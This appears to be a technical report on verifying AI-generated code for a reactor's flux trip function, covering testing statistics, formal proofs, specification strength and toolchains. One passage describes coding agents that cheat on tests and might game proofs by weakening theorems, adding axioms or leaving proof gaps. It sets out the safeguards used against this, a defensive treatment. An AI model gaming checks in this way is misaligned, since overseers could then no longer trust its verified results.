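A model's track record on one task can be a poor guide to its performance on another, even when both tasks are small. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 mini, write 6,800 programs for each of three programming-contest problems. The share that passed every test was 83% for the first problem, 60% for the second and 8% for the third. Newer models would probably do better, but the drop from 83% to 8% occurred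 with the same models and the same style of prompt.

Almeida and colleagues think the low figure reflects details such as the exact output format that the tests expected, rather than poor algorithms. A trip function also depends on such details. A program with perfect voting logic can still trip too late if it uses the wrong scale for its flux sensors. The programming language also mattered. For the first problem, two of the 1,700 C++ programs failed to compile or failed every test, compared with 858 of the 1,700 Pascal programs.

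A narrower record would be more convincing. The developer could keep the model version, the language and the specification format constant, and measure results only on trip functions that resemble the one the plant needs. Suppose the record is perfect, but the assessor sees a 30% chance that the new function differs in some way that matters. A cautious θ is then about 70%, which reduces the number of tests from 46,050 to 37,500, or by less than a fifth. A new model version would also put the record in doubt.

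### New code, new count

A test record applies only to the exact program that was tested. If the developer runs the prompt again and installs the result, the new program has passed no tests. The old program's 46,050 passed tests are evidence that the model wrote a good flux trip once in one attempt. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, the expected chance that the model's next attempt succeeds is two in three.

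This matters more because a small change in code can have a large effect. With physical structures, engineers can often assume that a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. Littlewood and colleagues stress that software is different because its logic is discontinuous, which limits what engineers can infer from successful tests and makes the effect of a change hard to predict. Two otherwise identical versions of the flux trip would respond differently to a reading of exactly 110% if one used "greater than" and the other "greater than or equal to".

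The developer can keep the record if the machine code has not changed. For example, a model might return the same program with different comments, and the same compiler could turn both versions into identical instructions. A script can quickly compare the two compiled files. If they differ at all, the developer needs either a convincing argument that the difference cannot affect the trip or a new set of tests.

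If the tests are automated, repeating them may be the easier choice. A simulation running a thousand times faster than real time completes 46,050 one-minute transients in 46 minutes. The same transients take 32 days on the protection computer itself, which is a strong reason to freeze the source file and make later changes by hand.

### Years of operation

Plant operation also tests a protection system, but slowly, because the system is rarely needed. Suppose 100 reactors run the same flux trip program and each needs it once a year. Ten years without a failure would give 1,000 demands, enough to claim with 99% confidence that the probability of failure is at most about 1 in 217 per demand. Claiming 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence would take 46,050 demands without a failure, or about 460 years of operation.

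The program also runs 20 cycles a second in each plant, or about 630 million a year. Nearly all of them have flux readings close to normal and require no action. These cycles can show that the program does not crash or trip needlessly, but they provide almost no information about how it handles a fast transient.

The task force gives operating experience no more weight than factory or site tests, and does not accept it as evidence of good design. The records must also cover the same software version, so a plant owner who let an AI model regenerate the trip function at each refuelling outage would never build up a useful record.

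A developer can still use the operating history of the parts that the model did not write. If AI-generated application code runs on an established platform, records from other plants can support claims about the platform, as long as those plants used the same platform functions in a similar way.

### Simulators written by a model

The task force recommends statistical testing wherever it is practicable. Preparation is often the difficult part, because it involves building a plant simulation, generating tens of thousands of realistic transients and writing the test harness, the program that feeds them to the software and records the results. Researchers have tried the method on software of the highest category. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on HARMONICS, a European nuclear research project, describes a case study that used statistical testing to estimate the failure probability of a simple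 shutdown system. The project team considered some parts of its overall approach immature.

Language models could make this preparation much cheaper, and none of the code they wrote for it would run in the plant. But the task force requires validation of plant simulation software that supplies test data. For a simulator written by a language model, this could mean comparing its output with recorded transients and with results from established reactor codes. Validators should take the sensor scale from the instrument documents, because if the simulator and the trip program used the same wrong scale, no test would reveal the error.

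Littlewood and Strigini noted that as computers made it practical to run large numbers of simulated tests, doubts about the harness and the oracle became more important than the number of tests. Suppose an assessor initially thinks a program is as likely to be good as bad, and sees a 5% chance that the harness passes every program it is given. Even after a billion successful tests, the assessor's confidence in the program rises only to about 95%, because a broken harness would have passed a bad program too.

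The testers can reduce that doubt, which more tests cannot remove, by running the harness on deliberately faulty programs. One could trip on exactly two signals, another could ignore R4b, and a third could use the wrong sensor scale. If the harness passes any of them, the testers have to repair the harness or add the missing kinds of demand before they count any successes for the real program.

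## Machine-checked proof of AI-generated code

Statistical testing only samples a program's behaviour, and a broken test harness can invalidate every result. A mathematical proof that the program meets its specification covers every possible input. Such proofs used to take experts years, but language models can now write many of them in minutes. This gives developers their strongest argument for qualifying AI-generated code.

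*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues, for software in general, that a model can write nonsense without harm while it searches for a proof, because a proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program, so experts can examine it thoroughly. If the checker accepts a proof that the flux trip code meets its specification, the regulator does not need to know how often the model makes mistakes, what data it learned from or whether it cheats on tests.

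This reasoning is sound, but only for the property in the specification. A regulator would still have to ask whether that property is the right one, whether the proof applies to the program that actually runs, and whether the checker can be trusted.

### How a proof covers every input

A formal specification describes what a program must do in an unambiguous, machine-readable notation. A proof is a chain of steps showing that the program's text meets the specification. A proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules.

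The proof covers the flux trip's 2⁵⁸ cases by induction over program cycles instead of checking them one at a time. It shows that the property holds in the first cycle after start-up, and that if it holds in any cycle, it also holds in the next. In the second step, the four readings are unknowns. If the code only compares them with 105 and 110, each reading gives three cases, whatever its exact value. A forgotten debugging branch that reacts to one particular reading would add a fourth case, and the proof would fail there, whereas equivalence partitioning relies on the unchecked assumption that no such branch exists.

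Researchers use two families of tools. Lean and Rocq are proof assistants in which a small kernel checks every step of a proof. Dafny and Verus (a tool for Rust programs) use an automatic solver, and the programmer or model adds hints until the solver succeeds. A common hint is a loop invariant, a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats. Solvers are convenient, but the user has to trust both the solver and the software that translates the problem into the solver's language. Together these are far larger than a kernel, so the argument from a small checker fits Lean and Rocq better.

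### A formal specification of the flux trip

An obvious property to prove is that if two or more valid channels read at least 110%, the reactor trips in the same cycle. This excludes the program that trips on exactly two signals. But a program that always trips also satisfies it, and a plant with that program could never start up. The specification needs a second property that forbids needless trips, and others for the latch and the faulty channels:

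| Property | Example of a wrong program it excludes |
|---|---|
| If two or more valid channels read at least 110%, the trip is on in the same cycle | Trips only on exactly two signals |
| The trip turns on only if the vote in R3 to R5 calls for it | Always trips |
| With two valid channels, one signal turns the trip on | Still needs two signals after two faults |
| With fewer than two valid channels, the trip is on | Treats faulty channels as healthy and quiet |
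| Once on, the trip stays on until a reset | Has no latch |
| If the operator presses reset and the vote no longer calls for a trip, the trip turns off | Can never clear a trip |

The list of six properties is incomplete. Suppose one channel reads 111%, then falls to 106% and keeps its signal on because of the hysteresis in R2. A second channel then rises to 110%. Two signals are now on, so R3 requires a trip, but only one channel currently reads 110% or more. A program that used current readings instead of signals whenever three or four channels were valid would satisfy all six properties but fail to trip in this case.

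It is safer to define the signals and the vote first and derive the trip from them. In the following lines, *valid* is the number of channels without a fault, and *on* is the number of those whose signal is on:

- **Signal** = reading ≥ 110, or (signal on in the last cycle and reading ≥ 105)
- **Demand** = (valid ≥ 3 and on ≥ 2), or (valid = 2 and on ≥ 1), or valid ≤ 1
- **Trip** = demand, or (trip on in the last cycle and no reset)

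Once the engineer has also fixed the starting state, these three lines determine the output in every cycle. The proof therefore rules out the two-second start-up delay, the filter that ignores readings above 120%, and any planted trigger that changes the trip output, even if nobody has guessed what the trigger looks like.

Writing the lines also settles questions that R1 to R6 left open, sometimes without anyone noticing. If the operator presses reset while two channels still read above 110%, the trip stays on, which seems right. But the first line also updates the signal of a faulty channel. If a broken sensor sticks at 150% and then recovers at 107%, the channel returns to the vote with its signal on. The safety analysts might prefer the signal to be cleared. Similarly, if the trip is off whenever the program starts, a brief loss of power could clear a latched trip, which R6 allows only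 an operator to do.

A model that translates R1 to R6 into formal notation could make these decisions silently, just as it could in C. If it then wrote code with the same decisions, the checker would accept the proof. People who understand the plant therefore have to approve the specification, which is much less work than reading the program. A reviewer who needs 33 hours for 5,000 lines of code can study a three-line specification in an afternoon and try it on every awkward case. A real protection system, with filters, bypasses and test modes, would need a longer specification, but it should be much shorter than the code.

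### Specifications that allow too much

In *DafnyCert* (2026), Silva, Amaral and colleagues precisely define a specification with a hole. Let A(x) be the set of outputs that a specification allows for a permitted input x. The specification is strong if A(x) contains exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if A(x) contains more than one for some permitted input. It is infeasible if some permitted input has no allowed output, and vacuous if it permits no inputs, since any program then satisfies it.

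Their tool checks whether a specification is strong by calling the program twice with the same input and trying to prove that the two results are equal. The verifier may use only the specification, not the code, so the proof succeeds only if the specification determines the result. To show that a specification is weak, the tool looks for a second program that also passes verification but gives a different output on some input. This method could in principle find the case of 106% and 110% if it were applied to the six properties of the flux trip, with the stored signals as part of the input.

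Weak specifications are common in the collections that researchers use to train and test models. One program in *DafnyCert* calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but its specification requires only that the answer is not negative. Silva and colleagues replaced the whole program with one that always returns zero, and Dafny verified it, even though the right answer for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1 is 462. The benchmark VeriEquivBench had labelled this specification strong. Among its files with a single method, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. In another collection, which people had labelled by hand, 19 of the 20 labelling errors were weak specifications marked as strong.

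A specification can also be almost empty. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for 164 simple tasks, ten times each, using another team's published method. The verifier accepted 99.1% of them, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition (a statement of what the result must be). For these programs, the verifier had checked, for example, that the program terminates, but not that it gives the right answer. Only 1.9% referred to a function or condition in a separate specification.

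Those figures reflect the method more than the model's ability, because the method's example prompt had no postcondition either. A postcondition written directly into the program can also be good without referring to a separate specification. Still, a developer who reported "99% verified" from such a run would badly mislead a regulator, because flux trip code with no postcondition could pass verification and never trip the reactor.

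Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which requires every program to refer to a separate specification. Of the programs it verified, 11.5% on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed tests withheld from the model. Most of these failures probably come from specifications that did not match the task's requirements, though faults in the tools or tests could explain some.

A strong specification can still be wrong. If someone writes 101 in place of 110, the specification still allows exactly one output for each input, but the output at 105% is wrong. The strength check shows that the specification fixes one output for each input, so the remaining review can concentrate on whether those outputs are correct.

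### Proofs about 123 open-source libraries

The largest published project of this kind is by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Theorem, a software verification company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

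*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that used 239 fuzz harnesses as specifications for proofs. Many open-source projects have these short programs, which feed random data to a library to try to make it crash. For each harness, the tools compiled the library and harness into a single program for a RISC-V processor, with extra checks that turn hidden memory errors into crashes. Claude then had to prove in Rocq that the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion, for every input smaller than 64 MB. Where Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the same for the patched version.

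A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, but nobody needs to read it. People do have to trust the harness, the exact theorem, the formal models of the processor and Linux, the Rocq checker, and the computer that runs the checker. The proofs apply only to single-threaded programs.

Reports on this work often compare it with seL4, an operating system kernel that took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. The comparison shows how much effort proofs used to take, but the two projects proved different things. seL4 has proofs that its C code implements a full specification of the kernel's behaviour, that the machine code matches the C, and that the kernel enforces security rules. Most of the library proofs show only that a test program does not crash, and a proof of that kind would not detect a flux trip that never trips.

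Some fuzz harnesses check for more than crashes, for instance that a file is unchanged after compression and decompression. According to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude also separately proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib conforms to the published standard for the format.

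Lim and colleagues object that a fuzz harness usually calls the library in only one way. In their example, a library reads bytes from a stream into a buffer, but limits each request to the stream's total length instead of the number of bytes left. The harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it, which is always safe, so the proof succeeds and is correct. But the library still has a bug, because a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream reads 16 bytes past the end.

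A harness that ran the flux trip for a single cycle from a fresh start would have the same weakness, because it would not check the latch, the hysteresis or a recovering channel. Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that cover every legal sequence of calls. They have published such harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges, since proofs about long sequences are harder. A trip function is simpler than most libraries in this respect because its only legal sequence is one call per cycle, with any readings, fault flags and reset signals.

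A developer could therefore write the three-line specification as assertions in a harness and use the same method. However, the inputs for one cycle fit into seven bytes, so the 64 MB limit would allow only about nine million cycles, or a little over five days of operation. The theorem would not cover an overflow after 49.7 days in a counter that the program itself advances. The limit is adjustable, but induction over cycles avoids it altogether.

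### How often models find the proof

Benchmarks for AI-written proofs have improved so quickly that figures from early 2026 are already out of date.

| Benchmark and task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench: restore missing hints in 782 Dafny programs | 68% at release | 92.7% in June 2026 |
| VeriContest: prove Rust programs correct against given specifications | 13.8% in May 2026, in Verus | 100% in October 2026, in Lean |
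| Vericoding benchmark: write verified Lean code from given specifications | 27% at release | No comparable later figure |

The older DafnyBench and Lean figures come from *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), and the newer DafnyBench result comes from *AxDafny* (2026). *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) falls between the two, reporting about 89% for the best single model.

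In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated all 1,007 VeriContest problems into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved every theorem in about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The earlier figure allowed only a single attempt in Verus, while Opus could revise its proofs, so the two results are not directly comparable. But Opus also used Verus to prove 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, which suggests that most of the gain comes from the model rather than the change to Lean.

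Much smaller models can do this work too. Claude Haiku 5.5 proved all ten theorems in a sample at every setting but the lowest, for about 50 cents to a dollar each.

The VeriContest problems are short programming-contest tasks, and each program computes one answer and stops. A protection function stores values between cycles, but its logic is usually simpler than a contest algorithm, so a current model would probably have little trouble with a proof for the flux trip. The same can't be assumed for a complete protection system, which none of these benchmarks covers.

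Models are weaker at writing specifications than at writing code. In the original *VeriContest* (2026) tests, the best model wrote correct code from an English description 97.5% of the time but a correct specification only 57.2% of the time. It got the specification, code and proof all right for 6.8% of the problems. In *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026), five of seven open-weight models produced no verified Dafny program when given only an English description.

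Better models will raise these figures, but formalising requirements is a different kind of task from proving. When a model writes a proof, a checker can automatically reject each bad attempt until one succeeds. No such check exists for whether a formal specification matches an English requirement, because the English is the only full statement of what the engineers want. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who write for a verification company, similarly conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling now that proofs are easier to produce.

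### Between the proof and the running program

A proof is about a mathematical description of the program. If a language model writes that description, it can change the program's meaning, a risk that *AutoSpec* (2026) calls "semantic drift". The proof would then be correct, but about a different program. A conventional translator with fixed rules is safer. Serbanuta and colleagues used one to translate the Rust code into Lean, then ran the Lean versions of 105 programs on 19,555 test cases. All the outputs matched those of the original programs, which is good evidence, but not a proof, that the translation preserved their meaning.

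Their agents restated 239 of the 1,007 specifications because the automatic translator could not handle them. Tests validated 658 of the restated specifications, including those the translator had handled. The rest relied on review by an AI agent, which checked only a sample in some groups. The reviews found no errors. For a reactor, a developer would want people to read every specification, which is feasible when there are only a few.

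Arithmetic is a common source of differences between a description and a program. Suppose the sensors send numbers from 0 to 4,095, where 4,095 stands for 150% of full power and 3,003 stands for exactly 110%. A program might convert a reading to per cent by dividing it by 4,095 and multiplying by 150. For 3,003, this gives 110 in exact arithmetic, and the signal turns on. In the 64-bit arithmetic that most computers use, rounding makes the result about 109.99999999999999, so the signal stays off. Multiplying before dividing gives exactly 110.

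The error hardly matters physically, since the next possible reading is 110.04%. But both programs would pass a proof that treats the numbers as exact. The same happens with the millisecond counter if the proof tool uses whole numbers without an upper limit, because such numbers never overflow. The tool therefore has to model the computer's own arithmetic. In the translation that Serbanuta and colleagues used, an overflow counts as a failure, so whoever writes the proof has to show that no operation can overflow.

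The proof usually doesn't cover timing either. "In the same cycle" means in the same pass through the program, however long that pass takes. If one pass took 80 milliseconds where the design allows 50, the property would still hold, but the trip would come late. *AxDafny* reports that its agent verified programs for 52 of 100 harder contest tasks, but only six of those programs passed the contest's own tests. Of the rest, 44 exceeded the time limit and two exceeded the memory limit. The researchers had compiled the programs to Python, a slow language, and contest limits are tight, so the proportion would be different for a trip function in C. The developer still needs a separate analysis of the longest time that one cycle can take.

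No proof about software covers the hardware. The processor may differ from its formal model, a memory cell may fail, or a sensor may drift.

Bugs in verified programs tend to turn up in the trusted computing base. kirancodes.me describes a test of lean-zip, a version of zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved in Lean. According to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), 105 million test runs revealed no memory errors in the application code, but they did reveal two bugs in parts the proofs did not cover. One was in the runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. For a flux trip written in C, CompCert's proof would cover most of the translation from source to machine code, with the exceptions Monniaux and Boulmé found.

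The checker also needs protection from the model. Agents that cheat on tests may also try to cheat on proofs, for example by weakening the theorem, adding a convenient axiom, or leaving a gap with Lean's placeholder for an unfinished proof. Serbanuta and colleagues guarded against all of these by letting the agent fill in only the proof, requiring the theorem to stay byte-for-byte identical to the original, and accepting only proofs for which Lean reported no axioms beyond its three standard ones. They then rechecked every accepted proof in a fresh copy of the project.

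These measures do not protect against the occasional critical bug in the checker. A mathematician is unlikely to stumble on one, but an agent that makes thousands of attempts might, even without intending to deceive. An assessor can reduce this risk by running the finished proof through a second checker that other people wrote. This would also fit the task force's preference for assessors who use different tools from the developer's.

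### Model checking and static analysis in nuclear plants

The nuclear industry has used formal methods for decades, mostly ones that need no handwritten proof. One is model checking, in which a tool searches for a reachable state that violates a property and, if it finds one, prints the sequence of events that led there.

The flux trip suits this method well because, once the engineer has reduced each reading to its band, the design has only the 16,384 cases of the partition tests. Suppose the latch gave priority to the reset button, and the engineer used the model checker to find out whether the trip can ever be off while two valid channels read above 110%. The checker would produce a counterexample two cycles long. In the first cycle, two channels rise to 112% and the reactor trips. In the second, the operator presses reset and the trip clears, although both channels still read 112%. An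 engineer without training in logic can follow this example and decide whether the design is wrong.

In Finland, the research centre VTT has used model checking for more than a decade to review protection logic for plant owners and the regulator. The method works best on function block diagrams. For AI-generated code without a diagram, a model checker would have to work from the C code or a separate formal specification.

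Static analysis examines code without running it. In Britain, the safety case for the protection system at Sizewell B included such an analysis in the early 1990s. Analysts used the MALPAS tool to compare the program with its specification, and they compared the machine code with the source. The program was much larger than a single trip function, and the work took a large team a long time.

Besides Astrée, analysts can now use Frama-C to prove that a C function meets a contract written above it. Berard and Kreckel mention both tools as suitable for the C code that Framatome's generator produces. They also note that IEC 60880 excludes recursion (functions that call themselves) and memory allocation during operation from the most critical functions. Both features make proofs much harder. Code from a language model is easier to analyse if it follows these rules, and a simple tool can reject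 any program that breaks them.

The European project HARMONICS tried to formally verify the complete software of a typical reactor protection system. According to CORDIS, the team broke the top claim, that the system meets its functional and timing requirements, into smaller ones. These included claims that each elementary function is correct, that data flow properly between the units, that the computer's self-tests do not interfere, and that the machine code is equivalent to the C code. The team used Frama-C, model checkers and equivalence checkers for different claims. It also used UPPAAL, a model checker that handles timing, on the design of a backup power supply.

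Some of the necessary tools did not exist when the project ended. The breakdown is still useful for AI-generated code because it shows how many claims there are beyond those about the trip logic itself. A language model may now be able to prove each elementary function correct for a few dollars. Scheduling, self-tests and network communication would still need their own specifications, and nobody has published an AI-written proof of those for a protection system.

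### What regulators accept

Chapter 1.9 of the 2022 common position lists proof that code correctly implements its specification among the possible benefits of formal methods. But a licensee gets no credit for using a formal method "per se". The licensee has to show what specific evidence the method supplies and how this contributes to the safety demonstration.

A developer could therefore gain a good deal by claiming that the program's trip output matches the three-line specification for every sequence of readings, fault flags and resets. A vaguer claim, such as that a model verified the flux trip in Lean, gains the developer nothing. The developer would also have to document the limits of the method, which for this proof include cycle time, hardware faults and any rounding that the tool does not model.

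The task force also requires objective evidence that others have used the same formalism and method successfully in an application with comparable properties. The 123 libraries are a poor match, since they run on Linux and most of the proofs only exclude crashes. Contest problems are not a much better match. A developer has a stronger case if it relies on the proof assistant's track record instead of the model's. Framatome already uses a compiler with a Rocq proof in its protection systems, and the seL4 proof covers a whole kernel. The developer could argue that an AI-written proof is no different, because the checker applies the same rules to every proof. A regulator might accept this argument for the proof but still want evidence about how the project wrote and reviewed the specification.

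All technical staff involved must be able to understand the formalism used to specify the system's requirements. The task force fears that plant engineers will not be able to read a mathematical text, or that people without enough training will use the method. This concern applies to the specification but not to the 600,000 lines of a proof, which only a computer has to read. Reactor physicists, instrument engineers and operators all have to be able to tell whether the specification is right, and few of them know Lean. The project could present the specification as a decision table or a function block diagram, with comments in ordinary language, and have a conventional tool translate it into Lean.

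The task force says that mathematical analysis cannot show that the system's requirements are valid. The project has to compare the formal specification with the results of an earlier plant safety analysis, and a model that proves theorems about the code cannot help with that comparison. The task force recommends tools that can "animate" a specification by running it directly on chosen scenarios. The safety analysts could then see what happens to a latched trip after a brief loss of power, and decide whether they want that behavior, before a model writes the code.

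## The toolchain needed, worked through for one trip function

A checker can compare code written by an AI model with an approved specification, but getting from the plant's hazard analysis to a protection program running on the installed computer takes several more steps. The toolchain below treats the AI model as untrusted, so people or conventional tools check everything it produces, and no claim in the safety demonstration depends on the model having worked well.

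In the last column, "used" means nuclear projects have used this kind of tool, and "unqualified" means the tool exists but has no nuclear qualification.

| Step | Input | Output | Evidence | Who answers for it | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Hazard analysis | Approved requirements | Reviews, links to the analysis | Safety analysts | Requirements databases: used |
| Formal specification | Approved requirements | Machine-readable specification | Results on agreed scenarios | Specification engineer, safety analysts | Model checkers: used. Strength checkers: unqualified. Check against engineers' intent: missing |
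| Generation | Specification, coding rules | C file | None about correctness | Engineer who runs the model | Local model: unqualified |
| Archiving | Prompts, model, all outputs | Stored record | Signed history of the C file | Configuration manager | Signing tools: unqualified. Agreed record format: missing |
| Trace check | C file, requirements | Trace table | A requirement for every condition | Independent verifiers | Trace databases: used. AI link finders: unqualified |
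| Static analysis | C file | Analysis report | No runtime errors or broken coding rules | Independent verifiers | Astrée: used |
| Proof check | C file, specification, proof | Acceptance or rejection | Correct trip output for every input | Independent verifiers | Frama-C: used in nuclear research. Lean: unqualified |
| Compilation | C file | Machine code | Compiler proof, check of the executable | Platform supplier | CompCert, Valex: used |
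| Testing | Executable, simulated transients | Test report | Behaviour and timing on the real computer | Validation team | Test rigs: used. AI-written simulators: unqualified |
| Installation and changes | Tested executable, change requests | Installed program | Configuration audit, impact analyses | Licensee | Configuration management: used |

### From the hazard analysis to the specification

Suppose the safety analysts find that in the fastest accident the flux rises by 40% of full power per second, and that the control rods must start to fall before it reaches 118%. The instrument engineers allow two percentage points for sensor error. If the rods are released 150 milliseconds after the flux crosses the limit, the flux rises another six points in that time. Subtracting both amounts from 118% gives 110%, the limit in R1.

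The calculation depends on a response time that R1 to R6 do not mention. If the sensors and relays take 50 of the 150 milliseconds, the program has 100. The analysts add this as a requirement, along with three others that settle questions the original six left open:

- **R7.** The trip output turns on within 100 milliseconds of the readings that call for it.
- **R8.** Each sensor sends a whole number from 0 to 4,095, where 4,095 stands for 150% of full power.
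- **R9.** A channel that recovers from a fault does not keep its old signal.
- **R10.** After power-up, the trip is on until an operator resets it.

The specification engineer then rewrites the formal specification in sensor units. The limit of 110% becomes 3,003, and 2,867 is the lowest whole number that is not below 105%. The line for a channel's signal now reads:

**Signal** = channel valid, and (reading ≥ 3,003, or (signal on in the last cycle and reading ≥ 2,867))

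A faulty channel now loses its signal, as R9 requires. The program no longer converts readings to per cent, which removes the risk of rounding errors in that step. R10 sets the starting value of the trip. R7 stays outside the formal specification, so the project has to cover it with a timing analysis and tests.

### Checking the specification against what the engineers meant

No tool can confirm that these lines express what the engineers want. *Intent Formalization* (2026) calls automatically translating informal intent into checkable specifications a grand challenge for AI coding. It distinguishes this from translating a complete text into logic, because people's requests are usually incomplete. R1 to R6 were incomplete too, and people who knew the plant had to add the rest.

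A project can still do a good deal with existing tools. Before the safety analysts see the formal specification, they write down perhaps 40 scenarios and the result they expect in each. A simple program then runs the specification on all 40 and lists the scenarios where the result differs from what the analysts expected.

The engineer can then test the scenarios by changing one detail of the specification at a time, such as 3,003 to 3,004 or "and" to "or". If a change alters none of the 40 results, a scenario is probably missing. For example, if the engineer changes the last vote in R4 from one of two to two of two and every result stays the same, no scenario has two faulty channels and only one of the other two with its signal on.

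A language model can safely propose more scenarios, as long as the analysts decide the right result for each. The method cannot reveal a kind of accident that neither the analysts nor the model proposed.

### Running and archiving the model

The engineer gives the model the approved specification, the coding rules and a description of the surrounding program. A plant operator would probably have to run the model in-house. *On-Premise AI Solutions for Nordic Nuclear Applications* (Sütfeld and Thore, 2025), a study of office uses of AI, draws on interviews with nine employees of the companies that run the Swedish and Finnish plants. All the companies restrict AI servers to their own premises and internal networks, and some do not let site-specific data leave the plant. The study left out safety-critical uses, but the rules for writing trip code are unlikely to be looser.

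These limits favour open-weight models, though the project team has to read the licence first. Meta's Llama 2 licence prohibited use in the nuclear industry. Such clauses are rare, and the common MIT and Apache 2.0 licences do not contain them. If the team trains the model further on plant documents, someone may be able to recover parts of them from the new weights, so the archived model may need the same protection as the documents.

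A model with 100 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, which is easy to store. Keeping the model usable for 40 years is harder, because it also needs its software and suitable processors. A newer processor may add numbers in a different order, and the tiny rounding differences can change the text the model produces. The archive therefore has to hold the generated code itself. It should also hold the rejected programs, so that an assessor can see how many attempts came before the accepted one.

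The archived model is mainly useful for investigating faults. If one appears in year 12, engineers can run the old prompt a few hundred times to see how often the model makes that mistake, and then look for the same mistake in other functions the model wrote.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, by Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026), offers a framework for choosing tests of language models in nuclear work, including requalification after a model enters service. It suggests that a minor update to an established model may need only a few tests, but notes that the field lacks common standards for evaluation. For an untrusted model, such tests are mainly useful for estimating how many attempts will fail.

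### Recording how the code was made

Version-control systems store each change to a program as a "commit", with the name of the person who submitted it. If a model wrote the change, the commit does not show which model it was, what the prompt contained or which files the model read.

To fill this gap, *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a signed record that links each commit to logs of the AI sessions behind it. The logs contain the prompts, the model's replies and its use of tools. The record identifies each log by a digest, a short code calculated from the file's contents, so if someone later edits a log, its digest no longer matches the one in the record. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells tools for storing and releasing software.

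A nuclear project would have to make the format stricter. The format requires a record to name an accountable owner, but naming the model and the human reviewers is optional. It also has no standard field for the settings that control the model's random choices, though a project could add one.

A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is complete or true. If an engineer asks another chatbot on a phone and types in the answer, the record omits that session and the signature is still valid. The project therefore has to control which models its staff can use, keep the logs where the coding agent cannot change them, and reject code that arrives without a record. Kainan and Hershman describe the components of such a system but do not report one in operation. They say no widely adopted standard exists for this kind of record.

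Other formats cover parts of the history. A build record in the SLSA format identifies the system that built a file, and the settings and components that system used. An AI bill of materials lists models and datasets. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against automatically treating any of these records as proof that software meets its requirements, that a person with authority approved it, or that the system is safe.

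A project might also want to trace generated code to the public programs the model learned from, for instance to check whether two suppliers' models copied the same faulty timer. The method in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) requires access to the training data, so it can work for a model trained on an open collection such as The Stack v2, but not for one whose training data is secret.

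### From the accepted file to the plant

The trace check, static analysis, proof and compilation must all use the same version of the C file. If the model tidies the comments after the proof and accidentally deletes a line of code, the compiled code will differ from the code that was proved. The build script should compare the file's digest at every step and stop if it has changed.

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software requires validation tests on the target hardware under representative environmental conditions. The tests must also show that the processor has enough time to spare. For R7, testers could raise two readings from 3,002 to 3,003 and measure the delay before the trip.

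The measured response time depends on when the testers raise the readings. Suppose the program reads its inputs at the start of each 50-millisecond cycle and writes its outputs at the end. If the readings rise just before the program reads them, the trip comes after about 50 milliseconds. If they rise just afterwards, it takes almost 100. A test rig that always raises them just before the cycle starts would record about 50 milliseconds every time, and a cycle that overran by 20 milliseconds would still seem to meet R7. The testers should raise the readings at random moments, with the processor under its heaviest load.

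Before loading the program, the licensee audits the system to confirm that it contains the right versions of everything. After loading, the licensee checks that the program is uncorrupted. The task force requires the program to be in read-only memory, so that neither a person nor a software fault can change it while it runs.

If the plant later lowers the limit to 108%, an engineer replaces 3,003 with 2,949 in the specification and in the code. The safety analysts also have to decide whether a gap of three points between the two thresholds is still enough. For safety systems, the task force does not distinguish between major and minor software changes, and it recommends no more than one change to a safety system at a time once the reactor contains fuel. A model's ability to rewrite many functions at once is therefore of little use here. But the old proof may fail with the new number, and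 a model could repair the proof without changing the code.

### Letting the model draft only the diagram

In a second design, the model drafts a function block diagram. Engineers correct and approve it, and an accepted deterministic generator turns it into C. Framatome forbids intervention only after the diagram is finished, so the model's work would end before that rule applies.

| What needs checking | The model writes C | The model drafts the diagram |
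|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, votes and latches | New code for each function | Ready-made, qualified blocks |
| C code against the design | A new proof for each function | The existing verifier |
| Runtime errors | Analysis of all the new code | Blocks qualified in advance, joined by simple code |
| Design against the requirements | Scenarios and human review | The same, with a drawing that plant engineers can read |
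| Sensor scale, limits and response time | Human review and tests | The same |

This design removes AI-generated code from the plant. The project no longer has to justify a language model as a code generator, and the model's coding mistakes, such as an overflowing counter, cannot reach the program. The model can still make mistakes in the logic, such as connecting a channel to the wrong input, entering 3,030 instead of 3,003 or leaving out the reduced vote in R4, and the generator would translate them into code. Engineers therefore have to check the diagram against the separately approved specification, and they can use a model checker to do this.

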